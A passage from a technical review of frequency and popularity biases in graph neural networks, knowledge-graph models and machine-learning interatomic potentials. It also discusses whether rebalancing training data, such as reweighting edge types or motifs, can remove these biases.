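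The table compares all test nodes with those at the unusual end of the homophily scale. In PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, the unusual nodes share a class with fewer than a quarter of their neighbours. In the other datasets, they share a class with at least three quarters of their neighbours, or at least half in Roman-empire. A positive gap means that the unusual nodes scored worse. Scores are macro-F1, which weights every class equally and has a maximum of 100. The gaps account for some classes being harder than others.

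| Dataset | Unusual nodes | Share of nodes | Gap, no edges | Gap, GCN | Gap, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Few matching neighbours | 13.7% | 19.7 | 36.4 | 35.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | Few matching neighbours | 17.9% | 10.6 | 35.0 | 36.6 |
| Roman-empire | Many matching neighbours | 4.5% | −2.2 | −9.6 | 10.6 |
| Amazon-ratings | Many matching neighbours | 12.0% | −18.5 | −50.9 | −32.4 |
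| arxiv-year | Many matching neighbours | 12.9% | 1.5 | 6.1 | 0.1 |

Rarity explains these results poorly. On Amazon-ratings, all seven models did better on the rare nodes, the GCN by 51 points. On Roman-empire, three models did worse on them and four did better. Rarity may partly explain the results on arxiv-year, where two models had gaps of about 6 points. This dataset has the same papers and citations as ogbn-arxiv, but the task is to predict the year of publication. In a further experiment, the team rewired edges while keeping every node's degree the same. Giving nodes more matching neighbours improved the scores of trained GCN and GraphSAGE models even where such nodes were rare.

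The network without edges also had clear gaps on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, so part of the difficulty does not come from message passing. A paper that mostly cites papers on other subjects may also have an unusual abstract.

This test of rarity is imperfect because Ness and colleagues chose the nodes at the extreme of the scale, which are not always the rarest. In PubMed, the group they tested contains 13.7% of nodes, while only 2.7% of nodes have between a quarter and half of their neighbours matching.

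### Retraining only the last layers

A model can misclassify a node because its representation lacks the necessary information or because the final layers use that information badly. To find out which, Ness and colleagues froze the part of each GNN that processes the graph and retrained either the last layer or the whole two-layer classification head. They grouped the training nodes by local homophily and gave more weight to groups with high losses. For comparison, they also retrained the entire network with the same weighting method.

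On PubMed, retraining GraphSAGE's last layer alone raised its score on the unusual nodes by 11.6 points, which is 71% of the 16.2-point gain from retraining the whole network. For the GCN, retraining the last layer gave only 21% of the full gain, but retraining the whole head gave 89%.

The team could make this comparison for 17 of the 30 combinations of GNN and dataset. The last layer achieved more than 70% of the improvement in 8 of them, and the whole head did so in 13. Frozen representations therefore often contain information that the original classifier doesn't use. This is encouraging for users of graph foundation models, who often freeze the pretrained network and train a small classifier on top, but the experiment included no pretrained models.

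These percentages compare partial retraining with full retraining, which is itself an incomplete fix. On PubMed, the GCN's gap was 36 points, and full retraining raised its score on the unusual nodes by only 12. Raising scores on the unusual nodes also often lowered scores on other nodes. The groups depend on the true labels of all neighbours, including those in the test set, so a user with few labels would have to estimate the groups.

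### Popular entities in knowledge graphs

In a knowledge graph, a model answers questions such as "Paris, *capital of*, ?" by ranking every possible entity. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) describes a study in which models were asked which genes are linked to a disease. For all 137 diseases tested, the models tended to favour genes with many links. This looks like frequency bias, but some genes may be involved in more diseases. Others may have more links only because biologists have studied them more, in which case the bias was already in the data.

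*Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) compares models on questions whose answers differ in popularity. In one case study, RNNLogic ranked the right answer first when it was among the most popular 1.5%, but ranked less popular right answers 23rd and 64th. ComplEx ranked the right answers second, second, ninth and ninth across the popularity groups. These results show that the same uneven data can affect two models very differently, but a few questions can't establish how large the bias is.

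Ordinary benchmarks can hide this bias. *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (2025) notes that popularity has a very similar distribution in training and test data, so a model gains by doing well on popular entities. The paper proposes to weight each test question by approximately

1 / (popularity of the right answer)^β

With β = 1, a question whose answer appears in 10 training facts counts 100 times as much as one whose answer appears in 1,000. With β = 0.5, it counts 10 times as much. The ranking of models can therefore depend on β, and the data don't determine its value.

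An entity's total popularity can also be the wrong quantity to measure. *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion* (Shomer, Jin and colleagues, 2023) instead counts how often an entity appears as the answer for a particular relation. A country might appear in thousands of facts but only once as the answer for the relation *has country*. A model could then learn a lot about the country but get little training in predicting it as the answer for that relation.

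Models such as ComplEx learn a separate vector for each entity, so a preference for one gene or country cannot carry over to a graph that lacks that entity. ULTRA works on knowledge graphs with new entities, but to carry a bias over to them it would have to learn a more general preference, such as one for entities with many links. These studies do not test whether it does.

### Materials near equilibrium

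Pretrained models are most advanced in chemistry and materials science, where they predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. These models are called interatomic potentials, and most are GNNs whose nodes are atoms and whose edges connect nearby atoms. The energies and forces they train on are calculated with density functional theory (DFT), a slow quantum-mechanical method. Many of the training structures come from relaxation, in which a program moves the atoms step by step until the forces on them almost vanish, so most of the structures are close to equilibrium, where forces are weak. A common training set, MPtrj, contains about 1.58 million snapshots of some 146,000 materials near equilibrium, according to *Are Universal Potentials Ready for Alkali-Ion Battery Kinetics?* (2026).

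Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested three such models on 1,000 compounds outside their training data. The team simulated the compounds at 1,000 kelvin to move the atoms away from equilibrium, then fitted a straight line to the models' predicted forces against the DFT forces. For each model, the slope was below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds. A slope of 0.86, for example, means that a DFT force of 2 units is predicted as about 1.72. The team calls this *softening* because the simulated material behaves like a spring that is too soft.

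The same error affects properties that engineers care about. The models underestimated the maximum vibration frequency in more than 90% of 229 materials. They also mostly underestimated the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through a crystal, with average errors of 0.30 to 0.49 electronvolts. A developer who relied on these predictions could overestimate how fast ions move through a battery material.

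Deng and colleagues attribute softening to the excess of near-equilibrium structures. This fits the mechanism described earlier, in which a model that cannot fully distinguish rare cases from common ones predicts values too close to the common ones. Much of the error is also systematic. For one lithium compound, the team multiplied all the energies predicted by the CHGNet model by a constant fitted to a single high-energy arrangement of the atoms. This raised the slope from 0.859 to 0.965, but reduced the average force error only from 0.190 to 0.166 electronvolts per ångström, so most of the error in individual forces had other causes.

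### Data or model size?

The team did not retrain the models on a more balanced mix, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. Later results suggest that model size matters at least as much. *Fast and Accurate Equivariant Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation* (Kavanagh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports predicted forces as a percentage of true forces in high-energy structures. The larger dataset in the table includes many structures far from equilibrium.

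| Parameters | Training structures | Predicted force, % of true force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 113 million, varied | 86.1 |
| 3.2 million | 113 million, varied | 95.0 |
| 6.8 million | 113 million, varied | 97.3 |
| 32.1 million | 113 million, varied | 97.9 |
| 6.8 million | 1.58 million, mostly near equilibrium | 96.7 |

For the model with 6.8 million parameters, training on the larger and more varied dataset improved results by only 0.6 points. The smallest model was also trained on that dataset and still underestimated forces by 14%. In a second family of models, however, the larger dataset improved results by about 4 points. Kavanagh and colleagues conclude that model size and training data both matter and that, surprisingly, model size had the larger effect.

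The two explanations are compatible, because a small model may devote its limited capacity to the most common structures. After training these models on the varied data, the team also fine-tuned them on about 10.5 million structures that were mostly at or near equilibrium. This may have brought back some of the bias, which complicates the comparison. Architecture may matter as well. *MatRIS* (2026) reports that its model's forces remained stable when the model was trained on MPtrj, and credits the architecture.

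Nong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) challenge the frequency explanation more directly in *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*. They tested nine models on more than 150,000 crystals, over 90% of which were in the MPtrj training data. Most of the models' predicted energies were too low after relaxation, including those of a model trained on many structures far from equilibrium. The errors were larger in crystals whose symmetry leaves the atoms more freedom to move. For the best model, the average error in a standard measure of stability was 41 millielectronvolts per atom in these crystals and 14 in the others.

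This is weaker evidence against softening than it seems, because the tests measure different things. Relaxation moves atoms to wherever the model predicts a lower energy, so it tends to reach structures whose energy the model underestimates. It can reach more of these structures when the atoms have more freedom to move. Energies could therefore be too low after relaxation, whatever caused the weak forces that Deng and colleagues found in shaken structures.

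As recently as October 2026, *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) described the training sets of most universal models as dominated by near-equilibrium structures, and linked this imbalance to both softening and poor accuracy under compression.

### Stretching the simplest molecule

Lee and Dieng (2025), in *Are Neural Scaling Laws Leading Quantum Chemistry Astray?*, examined whether more data and larger models would fix such errors. They tested models on the energy of a hydrogen molecule, H₂, at different distances between its two atoms. The energy curve should rise steeply when the atoms are very close, reach its lowest point at about 0.77 ångströms, and level off as the bond breaks.

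SchNet, a type of GNN, was trained at six sizes on up to 100,000 stable organic molecules. The average error on held-out molecules fell steadily with more data, as scaling laws predict, but the hydrogen curve did not improve. With 100,000 training molecules, models of every size predicted an almost flat line, with a slight peak where the lowest point should be. The average error did not reflect this failure because the held-out molecules were also stable.

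The result concerns missing data more than rare data. The closest two atoms in each training molecule were between 0.96 and 1.33 ångströms apart, so none were as close together as the atoms in H₂. The dataset also contained no two-atom molecules.

Models trained on 500,000 molecules from a second dataset produced roughly the right shape, but with kinks and the wrong behaviour at very short distances. About 6% of the structures in that dataset were saddle points, which often have partly broken bonds. Lee and Dieng attribute the improvement to the saddle points, but the dataset also included 15 two-atom molecules and a wider range of distances, and the experiment does not show which of these differences caused it.

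Finally, they tested five leading pretrained models, four of which had trained on OMol25, a set of more than 101 million calculations that includes compressed and stretched bonds. The models generally did well on H₂, but they made serious errors, including sudden kinks and diverging energies, on other two-atom molecules, such as lithium, nitrogen and oxygen. OMol25 contains two-atom systems with all of these elements, so the errors were not due to a complete lack of examples.

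Rarity could still contribute, because the 61,498 two-atom systems make up only about 0.06% of OMol25. But oxygen is among the most common elements in those systems, and the models still got its curve wrong. All five models also predicted that two bare protons attract each other strongly, although they should repel at every distance. This case has no electrons and is so far from ordinary chemistry that it tests whether a model has learned a physical law, not whether it favours common structures.

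### Which biases reach new graphs?

Softening is the clearest case of a bias that persists after pretraining, because it appeared in compounds that were not in the training data. But those compounds were also made of atoms and obeyed the same physics, so the experiments do not show whether a preference learned from one domain, such as friendship networks, carries over to another, such as roads.

There is even less evidence about motifs, because none of these studies counted triangles or stars in the predictions of a pretrained graph model. They therefore neither support nor refute the warning based on the graph recall tests. For local homophily, Ness and colleagues suggest applying their groups and retraining tests to foundation models pretrained on graphs with different levels of homophily.

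## Can rebalancing the training data remove such a bias?

Wang and colleagues suggest countering the bias they found in graph recall by "balancing/compensating the frequency of different graph motifs" in the training data of graph models. They propose this in a single sentence, did not test it, and don't say which motifs to balance or what frequencies to aim for. Both choices matter because every method of changing the frequencies has side effects.

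### Ways to change the mix

The simplest method is to choose which graphs the model trains on and how often. *Toward a universal foundation model for graph-structured data* trains its model on one of nine graphs at each step, chosen with equal probability, and samples 1,024 nodes from that graph. Cora, which has 2,708 papers, therefore gets as many steps as ogbn-arxiv, which has about 169,000. As a result, a paper in Cora is sampled about 60 times as often as one in ogbn-arxiv. This prevents the largest graph from dominating, but six of the nine graphs describe academic publishing, so academic graphs still get two thirds of the training steps.

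A developer could instead give each domain an equal share, but then the result depends on how the domains are defined. The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, for text, even optimal group weights cannot recover distinctions that the grouping has erased. For instance, if all social networks form one group, raising that group's weight cannot change the balance between networks with many triangles and those with few.

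A third method keeps the data as they are and multiplies each example's loss by

weight = target share / observed share

A developer can give both domains equal shares in a mix of 90% social and 10% road examples by weighting each social example by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each road example by 0.5/0.1 = 5. On average this has the same effect as drawing equal numbers from both domains, but the training signal is noisier because a few examples carry large weights. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the average loss is only as precise as it would be with 1/(0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5²) ≈ 36% as many equally weighted examples.

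Developers who train on artificial graphs can choose how common a property is, but only if their generator controls that property directly. For NodePFN, Choi and colleagues set homophily but not how often two neighbours of the same node are linked. Their graphs average 1,024 nodes and 12,706 edges, so about 2.4% of all pairs are linked. In a purely random graph of that size, two neighbours of the same node would also be linked 2.4% of the time. Even if every edge fell inside one of nine equal communities, the rate would be about 22%, compared with 61% in the Facebook sample.

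### Removing a shortcut in link prediction

Uneven sampling has worked most clearly against bias related to degree, the number of links a node has. Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* that well-connected nodes appear far more often than others in the true edges of the usual training and test data. The false edges are random pairs of nodes that are not linked to each other, and every node is about equally likely to appear in them. A method can therefore do well by assuming that pairs of well-connected nodes are linked.

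To show how much this helps, the team scored each pair by multiplying the two nodes' degrees, ignoring everything else about the graph. Over 90 graphs, this score had an average AUC of 0.83 and ranked 13th of 26 methods, ahead of several neural networks. If the logarithms of the degrees follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and linked nodes are no more alike in degree than chance would make them, the team's formula simplifies to

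AUC = Φ(σ)

where Φ(σ) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below σ. For σ = 1 this gives 0.84, and for σ = 2 it gives 0.98.

The remedy is to draw the false edges from a list in which each node appears once per link, so that true and false edges have the same degree distribution. The degree-only score then fell to 0.54, last of the 26. Aiyappa and colleagues also trained GNNs with the new false edges, and most became better at finding communities in artificial graphs of 3,000 nodes. The benefit was larger when degrees were more unequal.

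These GNNs were not pretrained on other graphs. The correction works because degree is a single number that is easy to match, but it does not remove every shortcut. Random unconnected pairs also tend to be far apart, while linked nodes often share a neighbour, so a model can still learn to rely too much on shared neighbours.

### GraphBFF's rotation through edge types

Meta's GraphBFF rebalances training data at scale, though it balances edge types and not motifs. Its training graph has 20 edge types, some far more common than others. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues worried that common types would dominate training and that rare ones, which can be especially informative, would give an erratic signal. They prepare the data in two stages.

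*KL-Batching* decides which parts of the graph to load from storage. An algorithm first cuts the graph into small clusters. The team then compares the mix of node types in each cluster, p, with the mix in the whole graph, p_G, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p(t) ln [p(t) / p_G(t)]

where the sum runs over the node types *t*. The result is zero if the two mixes are identical and grows as they diverge. The program loads the most typical clusters first, filling each batch up to the memory limit. Because pretraining uses only part of the graph, the least typical clusters are never used.

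This measure gives higher scores to clusters dominated by rare node types than to clusters that lack them. Suppose 90% of nodes are accounts and 10% are devices. A cluster of only accounts scores ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11, while a cluster of only devices scores ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. KL-Batching would therefore discard the device cluster long before the account cluster. If rare types tend to occur together, this stage could remove much of the data that the next stage is meant to protect.

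*Round-Robin Batching* then divides each loaded batch into pieces small enough for a GPU. It goes through the edge types in a fixed cycle, and at each step the model learns to predict edges of only one type. When a rare type runs out, it reuses that type's edges from the beginning. With 20 types, each gets about 5% of the steps. A type that makes up 0.1% of the edges therefore gets 50 times its natural share, mostly through repetition. Repeated examples are less useful than new ones, as the comparison of distinct and repeated graphs in *A Common Language for Dynamic Graphs* showed.

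Bechler-Speicher and colleagues report that this schedule makes training more stable and covers the edge types better, but they don't compare it with ordinary batching. Their only ablation removes parts of the attention mechanism, so GraphBFF's strong results don't show that either stage helps. They also don't settle whether developers should favour rare types in pretraining or leave them to fine-tuning. GraphBFF samples its false edges uniformly, so the rotation doesn't address the degree shortcut either.

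### Why motifs are harder to balance

Every edge in GraphBFF's data has exactly one type, so a developer can give one type more weight without changing the weight of the others. Tokens in a text can be reweighted in a similar way, because each position holds one token with its own loss. But a single edge can belong to many motifs, so giving one motif more weight can also change the weight of others.

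Four people who are all friends with one another form four triangles and no open two-paths (routes of two edges whose ends are not linked). If two of them stop being friends, two triangles disappear, two open two-paths appear, and the number of three-pointed stars falls from four to two.

A simple identity lies behind this. A node with *d* links is the middle of d(d − 1)/2 two-paths, and each triangle contains three two-paths with linked ends. Adding up over all nodes gives

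3 × triangles + open two-paths = sum of d(d − 1)/2

For the four friends, both sides equal 12 before the break and 8 after it. If a developer removes triangles while keeping every degree fixed, the graph must gain three open two-paths for each triangle it loses. The developer therefore can't balance triangles and open two-paths independently without changing the degrees.

Rebalancing by choosing whole graphs leaves each graph intact, but balancing one motif can unbalance other properties of the data. SNAP's Facebook sample has about 420 times as many triangles per edge as its California road network, so for each to supply half of the triangles, the road network would have to supply 99.8% of the edges. Equal triangle counts are also the wrong target for link prediction, because the model learns how often two nodes with a shared neighbour are linked, and that rate depends on the number of open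 two-paths as well as the number of triangles.

### What happened when researchers reweighted

The closest test of motif balancing comes from ordinary supervised learning. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *TopoImb* that a class can contain both common and rare structures. For instance, many more mutation-causing molecules contain the group NO₂ than NH₂, so a classifier may learn to recognise only those with NO₂. *TopoImb* learns templates of local structures, so it does not need a list of motifs. It also trains a second network to put more weight on the structures that the classifier handles badly.

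One test used artificial graphs in three classes: grids and ladders, cycles and wheels, and trees and houses (a house is a square with a triangle on top). The classes differed in size, and some shapes were much rarer than others in the same class. The table compares *TopoImb* with standard methods for rare classes. GIN, like GCN, is a type of GNN.

| Method | Average over classes (macro-F1) | Average over shapes (accuracy) |
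|---|---|---|
| GCN | 68.5 | 55.1 |
| GCN, rare classes weighted more | 47.5 | 48.2 |
| GCN, rare classes repeated | 48.0 | 47.9 |
| GCN with TopoImb | 73.9 | 61.6 |
| GIN | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| GIN with TopoImb | 99.2 | 99.8 |

Both standard methods did serious harm here. The GCN's AUC rose slightly, so it could still rank the graphs about as well as before, and the damage was probably in where it drew the line between classes. The difference between the two networks matters more. GIN adds up messages from neighbours, which lets it distinguish more structures, and without any reweighting it beat the best GCN by more than 20 points. The GCN's inability to tell shapes apart therefore accounts for most of the apparent problem with rare shapes.

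Reweighting has also worked poorly for rare classes in real graphs. *GraphIFE* (2025) reports results for citation networks in which the largest class has 100 times as many training examples as the smallest. On Cora, giving rare classes more weight raised the average accuracy per class from 64.1% to 64.9% but lowered overall accuracy from 73.6% to 72.4%. On PubMed, it lowered both by more than a percentage point. Reweighting makes the few examples of a rare class count more in training but adds no variety. GraphENS, which creates new nodes for rare classes, raised PubMed's average accuracy per class from 56.5% to 71.1%.

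None of these experiments involved pretraining or counted motifs in a model's predictions. *A Survey of Imbalanced Learning on Graphs* (2023) calls imbalance in the structure of whole graphs "largely underexplored".

### The cost of a different mix

Even perfect rebalancing replaces one assumed mix of graphs with another. In the earlier example, where nine tenths of the training pairs came from social graphs and the rest from roads, the best prediction for an ambiguous pair was 36.5%. With equal weights, it is 22.5%, halfway between the 40% for social graphs and the 5% for roads. This is closer to the truth for roads, but too low if nine tenths of the pairs the model is used on are social.

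The table gives the average loss for ambiguous pairs under each training mix. Lower is better.

| Where the model is used | Trained on 90% social | Trained on equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 90% social, 10% roads | 0.656 | 0.706 |
| Equal shares | 0.579 | 0.533 |
| Roads only | 0.482 | 0.317 |

Each training mix outperforms the others on data that matches it. A developer therefore has to justify the target mix by saying where the model will be used, which nobody knows in advance for a general-purpose model.

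One approach is to protect the domain where the model would otherwise do worst. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describes DoReMi, a method for language models that compares the model's loss on each domain with that of a reference model and raises the weight of domains where the gap is large. If we measure the gap from the best possible loss in each domain, this rule gives roads about 56% of the weight in the example, and the prediction falls to 20.5%. That limits the worst error but makes the model even less suited to a mostly social world. The learned weights can also be unstable, because noisy losses make them swing during a single pass through the data, and they may settle only after the model has processed much of the corpus.

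Rebalancing does have a benefit that the table leaves out, which is a much stronger training signal for learning the clues that tell the two domains apart. Telling them apart would cut the average loss by 18% with equal weights, compared with 5% under the original mix. Once the model recognises a road graph, the mix hardly affects its prediction. With evidence of 729 to 1 for "road", the prediction is 5.4% under the original mix and 5.0% under equal weights.

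A developer who knows how the model will be used can also leave pretraining unchanged and rebalance later, for example by retraining only the last layers on balanced data, as Ness and colleagues did with ordinary GNNs.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

To test whether motif frequency causes a bias, researchers would need to pretrain identical models on collections of graphs that differ only in how often triangles occur. They can come close to this by rewiring graphs. If nodes b and d have the same label, a program can replace the edges a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b, provided that neither of these exists already. Every node keeps its degree, and the number of edges between nodes with the same label stays the same. A large graph allows many such swaps, so the program could keep those that add triangles for one collection and those that remove them for another. Distances and communities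 would still change, so the researchers should measure those too.

The models need to start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps on the same number of distinct graphs, and each run needs several repeats with different random seeds. To test both the cause and the remedy, one group of models could train on 90% triangle-rich graphs, another on equal shares, and a third on the 90% mix, reweighted to make the shares equal. Sample sizes need particular care. *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026) retested link predictors with degree-corrected false edges and compared the results with those from the same number of uniformly drawn false edges, so that an effect of sample size would not be mistaken for an effect of degree.

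The model must also be able to detect triangles. Tichelman and colleagues built a graph of 5,000 featureless nodes, each with exactly three links, and fine-tuned models to classify each node as belonging to a triangle, a four-node cycle, a five-node cycle or none of these. Always answering "none" is right 64% of the time. GraphPFN scored 67% and a GCN 63%, while Wander, which uses random walks, scored 97.5%. A null result from a model that cannot recognise triangles would be weak evidence about models that can.

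After pretraining, the researchers would hide some edges in graphs from domains absent from the training data, such as roads and protein networks, and have each model predict them without fine-tuning. Random graphs should serve as a control. Wang and colleagues' motif scores would allow a comparison with language models, but they can exaggerate a few mistakes, so it is safer to compare the predicted and actual numbers of edges. If 50 of 1,000 pairs of nodes that share a neighbour in a road network are linked, the model's probabilities for those 1,000 pairs should add up to about 50, after correcting for the share of false edges in training. A model that gave every pair a probability of 36.5% would predict 365 links.

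If frequency is the cause, this total should rise with the share of triangle-rich graphs in training, especially when the model receives too little of the graph to recognise its domain. If the total is too high by the same amount for every training mix, the cause is probably the architecture or the training task. Rebalancing would succeed if it brought the total for road graphs closer to its true value without pushing the total for social graphs too far below its own.

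No published study seems to have done all of this, although recent studies have done most of the parts. Tichelman and colleagues pretrained Wander on alternative generators that differ in clustering, so this property can be changed. *A Common Language for Dynamic Graphs* varied the mechanisms in its generator while keeping the training budget fixed, and found that no single mechanism was best for every test graph. But it measured how well the model ranked the right answers, not whether the wrong ones shared a pattern.

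*Flatten Graphs as Sequences* (2025), which introduces a graph-generating transformer called AutoGraph, uses a more suitable measure. It compares the degrees, clustering and small patterns of the generated graphs with those of real ones. Pretraining on artificial graphs improved the match on larger datasets but made it slightly worse on small artificial ones. The decline might be a leftover preference from pretraining, but the experiment can't confirm this because it only compared pretraining with no pretraining, without varying the motifs in the pretraining graphs. AutoGraph was also fine-tuned on each target dataset before the test, which could have removed much of any bias.
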